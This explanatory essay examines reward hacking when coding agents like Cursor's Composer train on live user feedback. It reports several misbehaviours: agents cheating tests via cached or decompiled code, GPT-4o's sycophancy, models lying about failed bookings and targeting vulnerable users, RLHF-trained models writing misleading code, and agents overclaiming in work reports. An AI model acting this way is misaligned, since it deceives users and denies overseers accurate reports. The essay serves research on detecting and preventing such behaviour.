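Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users who are trying to get something done will object, so each attempted hack is in effect reported as a bug.

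They are right about one large class of tricks. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a conference talk, Cursor's Lee Robinson describes agents that searched a project's Git history (its record of past versions) for the finished solution, or looked online for copies of a public test. These tricks work only when the answer already exists. When a shop owner asks for a new feature, the project's history doesn't contain it, so an agent trained on live requests gains nothing by looking for it.

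But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues say, and in both of their examples it didn't. The users who got a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor had thrown out the records that would have shown it. Users who were asked too many questions may also have been annoyed, and the reward didn't account for that. Cursor's staff caught the fall in editing by monitoring the edit rate, which they could have done equally well in a simulation.

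It gets weaker still when the user doesn't notice the problem. Suppose the ticket page crashes now and then, and Composer can't find the cause. If it admits this, 70% of users are dissatisfied, for an average reward of −0.4. If it hides the error, the page loads but some orders silently disappear. Users who notice give −1 and the rest give +1, so hiding the error earns 0.8 on average if 10% notice in time and 0 if half do. Admitting the failure earns more only if over 70% of users catch the problem within the few hours that the reward covers.

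Hardly any users would catch a security hole that quickly. Xia and Miller found that merged agent code introduced more security weaknesses than human code, which suggests that even project maintainers often miss such holes. So live users are good at exposing an agent that visibly fails or pesters them, but not one whose faults take days to surface. Cursor's evaluations before each release might catch some of these faults, but only the kinds that somebody thought to test for.

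### Simulated training in Composer 2 and its successors

Cursor described its simulated training in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), published in the same month as its post on live training. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on code. It then used reinforcement learning in copies of the Cursor environment, where the model made several attempts at each task. The reward depends on whether the code is correct, how concise it is and whether it follows good engineering practice. Every token in an attempt gets the same final reward, including those in the summaries the model writes for itself when it runs out of room in its context window.

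The team added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for behavior such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also watched for new bad habits. At one point the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, similar to the padding in GitHub's completion model. Training environments can also check the arguments of tool calls more strictly than the product does, which would discourage broken calls before any user sees one.

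Where live training seems to have made Composer faster as a by-product or for reasons Cursor hasn't given, the simulation has an explicit charge for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted count of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, going from 0 to 3 units of effort raises the penalty by 2, while going from 99 to 102 raises it by only 0.3. A few wasted steps therefore matter much more on a quick question than on a long job.

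The team has separate evaluations for ambiguous prompts and for questions that should not lead to code changes, to judge when Composer should ask and when it should edit. Evaluations like these might have revealed the drift towards clarifying questions without involving users.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The live results measure something else, so they can't be compared with this gain, but the sizes of the changes fit Cassano's account, in which the model learns its skills in simulation and live training refines them. The technical report doesn't list users' responses among the rewards, though Cassano said in the interview, a couple of weeks after the launch, that Cursor was also doing live training and shipping a new version every few hours.

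Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced the next version in May and addressed credit assignment. In a response with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely changes the final reward. So Cursor adds a short hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. Suppose the model chose the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint and 2% of the time with it. Training then moves the probability without the hint towards 2%, for that turn only. This correction is much more precise than one reward spread over the whole response, but a person or program has to identify the wrong step, and a user's dissatisfied reply rarely does.

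Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working project and the model has to rebuild it until the tests pass. The model found ways to cheat on some of these tasks. Once it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools.

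Since then, Cursor has said less publicly about live rewards. Robinson's talk describes two loops. In the outer loop, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, comments and A/B tests help Cursor decide which weaknesses to work on and which evaluations and tasks to build. In the inner loop, the model trains on those tasks. In this setup, users' responses influence training indirectly, much as they do at GitHub.

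Cursor's next model came out of its partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its release in July. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that record how users interact with codebases and tools, and agents built the environments for reinforcement learning. The model therefore learns from users' behaviour, whether or not that behaviour also serves as a reward. The data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, one of the checks in the live training cycle. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours.

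The two Grok announcements and the one for Composer 2.5 don't mention real-time RL. Cursor may still use it, since companies leave a lot out of product announcements. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build in November, so newer accounts may use that name.

Longer tasks make live training harder. A developer who sends 20 short requests a day produces up to 20 rewards, while one who hands over two four-hour jobs produces at most two, and each reward has to cover far more steps. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be clearer, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. They plan to adapt the cycle, and Cassano says Cursor will eventually have to lengthen it. A four-hour task would leave only one hour of a five-hour cycle for everything else.

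Cursor also wants to tailor Composer to particular organisations by training on their interactions with it. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, so those customers would first have to agree to share their data.

### What Cognition has said

Cognition, which makes Devin and the Windsurf editor, has also let users' behaviour influence a reward, but in a more limited way. For SWE-check, a bug-finding agent, it aligned the training reward with what people did in internal trials, including how long they waited before switching to something else. Applied Compute, its training partner, says the two companies used these waiting times to set a penalty for slowness in the reward. The training used code from public repositories and none from Windsurf's customers.

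As an invented example, if a quick check finds 60% of bugs and 90% of users wait for it to finish, 54% of the bugs reach a user. If a slower check finds 80% but only half of users wait, 40% reach a user. A reward for finding bugs alone would favour the slower check. Here the behaviour of a group of users sets the size of one penalty, which engineers can inspect and change, whereas in Cursor's live training each user's response can change the weights directly.

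Cognition has relied on similar trials for its general coding agents. It says that heavy internal use drove its tuning decisions for SWE-1.5 and let it tune for user experience in a way general-purpose rewards couldn't. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition said that training had left the next model overthinking and checking its own work too much, and it gave a small group of users early access to collect feedback for tuning the model's behaviour. A month later, Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues (2026) announced in *Introducing SWE 1.6* that they had redone the reinforcement learning stage from scratch to optimise for intelligence and user experience together. It is still unclear how much of the early users' feedback went into the reward and how much went to engineers who adjusted the training by hand.

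## When approval is the reward: the incentive to please users

Composer's two reward hacks, the broken tool calls and the needless questions, were at least visible to the people using it. A model trained on approval could also learn to make faulty work look right, which users wouldn't notice. Approval can teach a model three different habits:

- **Offering only what is easy to accept.** GitHub came to think that optimising Copilot for acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.
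- **Exploiting how the company records the signal.** Composer made broken tool calls because Cursor discarded the examples that contained them.
- **Misleading the user.** An agent that has written `return age > 18` might report that it tested the age limit and that everyone aged 18 or over can buy a ticket.

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a coding assistant that learned to mislead users because it was trained on their approval. The evidence comes instead from a chatbot, two experiments and several recent studies of how coding agents describe their own work.

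A short formula explains why a reward can't tell misleading from improving. If c is the share of the model's work that is correct, a the share of correct work that users approve, and f the share of wrong work that they approve, then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose 60% of a model's work is correct, and users approve 95% of the correct work and 30% of the wrong work. Overall approval is 69%. If the model improves until 70% of its work is correct, approval rises to 75.5%. If it gets no better but misleads users into approving half of the wrong work, approval rises to 77%. Misleading users would also weaken the incentive to improve, because turning a wrong answer into a correct one would then raise its chance of approval by 45 points instead of 65.

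### Thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o's reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

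OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards at once, for qualities like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in its early assessment, this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

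In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can be frank or flattering. The main reward scores the frank answer 0.2 higher, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the ratings count at half weight, the frank answer still scores 0.05 higher overall. At full weight, the flattering answer scores 0.10 higher, and training moves the model towards flattery although the main reward hasn't changed.

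OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, but none of its behaviour evaluations tested for sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, so they partly repeated the signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

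OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily but did not explain how it would measure that. It has since said that problems such as deception can block a launch even when the metrics look good, and that it will test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

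The OpenAI case is the best evidence that rewarding approval can make a widely used product worse, although OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published the effect of the ratings alone. It applies only partly to coding assistants, because developers can run the code, while people asking for personal advice can rarely test the answer. The closest parallel is what an agent writes to the user, such as its reply when a developer asks whether a design is sound. An agreeable reply would probably draw fewer of the dissatisfied messages that Cursor counts, even if the design is bad.

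### A failed booking that the user can't see

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users' ratings are the only reward, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the conversations that the simulated users had rated especially good or bad, in a cycle much like Cursor's.

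In the setting most like a coding agent's work, the user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see, and users tend to give a bad rating if they are told about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

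The researchers wrote all of those simulated users to reward bad behaviour. In another setting, where users discussed personal problems such as drug use, they made only some users easy to manipulate. Even when these made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice. It used background details about each user to tell the two groups apart.

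Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the rest. A model that treats everyone alike would average −0.96 by encouraging harm, so it wouldn't learn to. A model that can recognise the 2% earns +1 from them by encouraging harm and +1 from the others by behaving well. The ratings of the other 98% then do little to discourage the behaviour, because it doesn't happen in their conversations.

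The experiment doesn't show how often real users reward manipulation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their setups are unrealistic and argue only that a few such users probably exist. Coding agents have the information they would need to target these users, though. A project may have no tests, or the user may mention that they can't program. If those users approve unfinished work, training could teach an agent to claim success to them while reporting carefully to professional teams. A professional can usually inspect the agent's commands, but someone who can't read them has little way to check its claims, much like the person waiting for a flight.

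### Wrong programs that pass the evaluator's tests

In a third case, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used code and human evaluators to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates people's judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on short programming problems from APPS, a public benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem.

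The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for code, so they looked at how people checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests (the ones the original model's programs passed most often) and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's judgements.

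Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

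The second row covers only problems that both versions got wrong. Overall approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, though the model had never trained on those tests. These programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their tests.

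When the researchers rewarded programs only for passing all the tests, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less often. So the reward's weak tests seem to have caused much of the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged the study after examining its code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They don't dispute that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll co-led the experiment with simulated users. They object mainly to the study's other task, answering questions about long stories. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained the answer, and the reward model never received the story. After they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

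On the programming task, the critics found that the software had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. They didn't repeat the human evaluations. In a version of the critique on the LessWrong forum, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they add that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result. The post includes a reply from the original team, which argues that such truncation is common in popular training software and that real reviewers often don't have time to read the full story either.

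The question-answering result is now weak evidence, but the programming result is stronger. When the same team trained a model on all the tests, it misled people much less. If that training used the same length limits, truncation can't fully explain the programming result.

This case is the most relevant of the three to coding assistants. The evaluators could run the code and had money at stake, yet they approved nearly half of the wrong programs. A user who presses Tab after a second, perhaps meaning to check the code later, would probably do worse. But the programs were short puzzles that nobody went on to use, while a working developer keeps using the code and has more chances to find the fault.

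### How coding agents describe their own work

Users often judge an agent's work by its final report. Recent studies find that these reports are often wrong, usually in the agent's favour.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent wrote that it had fixed missing database tables, but its code discarded every instruction that would have created them. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and complained.

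Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit within their context windows. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 53% of those incomplete reviews it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention that it had left files unopened. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed the defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

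*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, found nine reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that agents tend to overstate their success, since random errors would include some false reports of failure.

Flattery varies more between products. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes scenarios in which the user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. In six replies each, Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along with the user without pointing out the contradiction, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so every time. Six replies are too few for a ranking, but the spread suggests that capable agents don't have to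 be sycophantic. Sycophancy can also take the form of unnecessary edits. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes agents that keep changing code on request when no change is warranted, though each edit looks plausible by itself.

None of this shows that training on users' approval is the cause. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from sycophancy, because their prompts expressed no opinion for the agent to agree with. Any reward given for apparent success, including a score from another model, could have the same effect. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, which simulates the computer environment an agent works in and learned to add assurances of success to its output. These raised its scores from a model judge without making its predictions more accurate. The same could happen with a grader like GitHub's.

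### Which mistakes developers catch in time

Running the code quickly exposes some false claims. The missing database tables caused an error as soon as the user restarted the server, and a reward based on complaints would have penalised that response. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, 40% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions.

But in all these cases, a user had noticed something. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) has the same limitation, because its analysis of 20,574 sessions counted a problem only when the developer visibly corrected or objected to the agent. It would miss problems that developers silently fixed themselves or never found.

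Users don't notice some faults right away. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to make sure that certain database tables had the right indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped any table whose key already combined several columns. A missing index usually makes a program slower without breaking it, so the user might not notice until the table grew much larger. Tangled code works at first but slows developers down months later, and in the experiment by Wen and colleagues it also made errors harder to find.

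A reward based on complaints misses faults like these, just as it misses security holes. Over time, an agent trained this way could make fewer false claims, but the ones it still made could become harder to detect.

### Waiting longer and adding tests

A company can wait longer before scoring the work, or combine users' responses with tests. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of each change. An approval earns +1 and a rejection −1. The correct work comes with a report that one part is untested, and 80% of users approve it. The faulty work comes with a confident report, and 90% approve it within an hour. Half of those users find the fault within a week if it is an ordinary one, but only one in a hundred do if it is a security hole.

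| | Approval within an hour | Same, but a failed test counts as −1 | Approval after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work, frank report | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary fault that a test catches | 0.80 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Ordinary fault that no test catches | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Security hole that no test catches | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

When quick approval is the only reward, all the faulty work gets a higher reward than the correct work. Tests fix this only for the faults they cover, and waiting only for faults that users find in time, so neither helps with the security hole.

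Waiting also has drawbacks, since by then the company may have replaced the model, and people may have changed correct code for unrelated reasons. The company could instead train a reward model on old records to predict which work users will still be happy with after a week, and use it to score new work immediately. But the coding model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The effect of tests depends on how the company combines them with approval. In the table, a failed test overrides the user's approval. If the company instead added a test score of +1 or −1, with a weight below 0.1, to the approval score, the faulty work that fails a test would still earn more than the correct work. OpenAI had a similar problem when new signals weakened its main reward.

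The tests also have to be good. The model that learned to mislead evaluators was rewarded entirely on tests, but only on the two easiest for each problem. An agent that writes its own tests could make them just as easy, so someone else should write the tests used in the reward, although that is expensive.

### Penalising false reports, or only monitoring them

A company could also penalise false reports directly. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the sound ones. The same language model caught 60% when simply asked to look for such claims.

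Suppose a false claim of success raises approval from 40% to 80%, adding 0.8 to the reward. With that detector, a penalty of about 0.94 would be enough to remove the incentive. But training might favour false claims that the detector misses. If it caught only 30% of false claims, the penalty would have to be about 2.9.

Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about success but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. Mixing in ordinary safety training helped little, even when it made up 75% of the data. A coding agent penalised for false claims might likewise learn to omit information instead. In the file reviews, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 8 of 100 runs but failed to mention the gap in 54.

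This is a reason to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for monitoring. Monitoring has to cover groups of users as well as averages. If an agent's rate of false reports rose from 10% to 90% for 2% of users, the overall rate would rise only to 11.6%. When Williams and colleagues gave standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity to the model that had learned to target 2% of users, it scored no differently from the original model. They argue that a company has to check conversations like those in its training data, which outsiders usually can't do.

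The most direct measure to monitor is f, the share of wrong work that people approve, which Wen and colleagues measured with their evaluators. A company could have experts identify faulty outputs from the old and new versions of a model, then ask other developers to judge them under normal time pressure. Reliably detecting a rise in f from 30% to 35% would take about 1,400 faulty outputs from each version. This test is far too slow for a model that changes every few hours, but feasible a few times a year.
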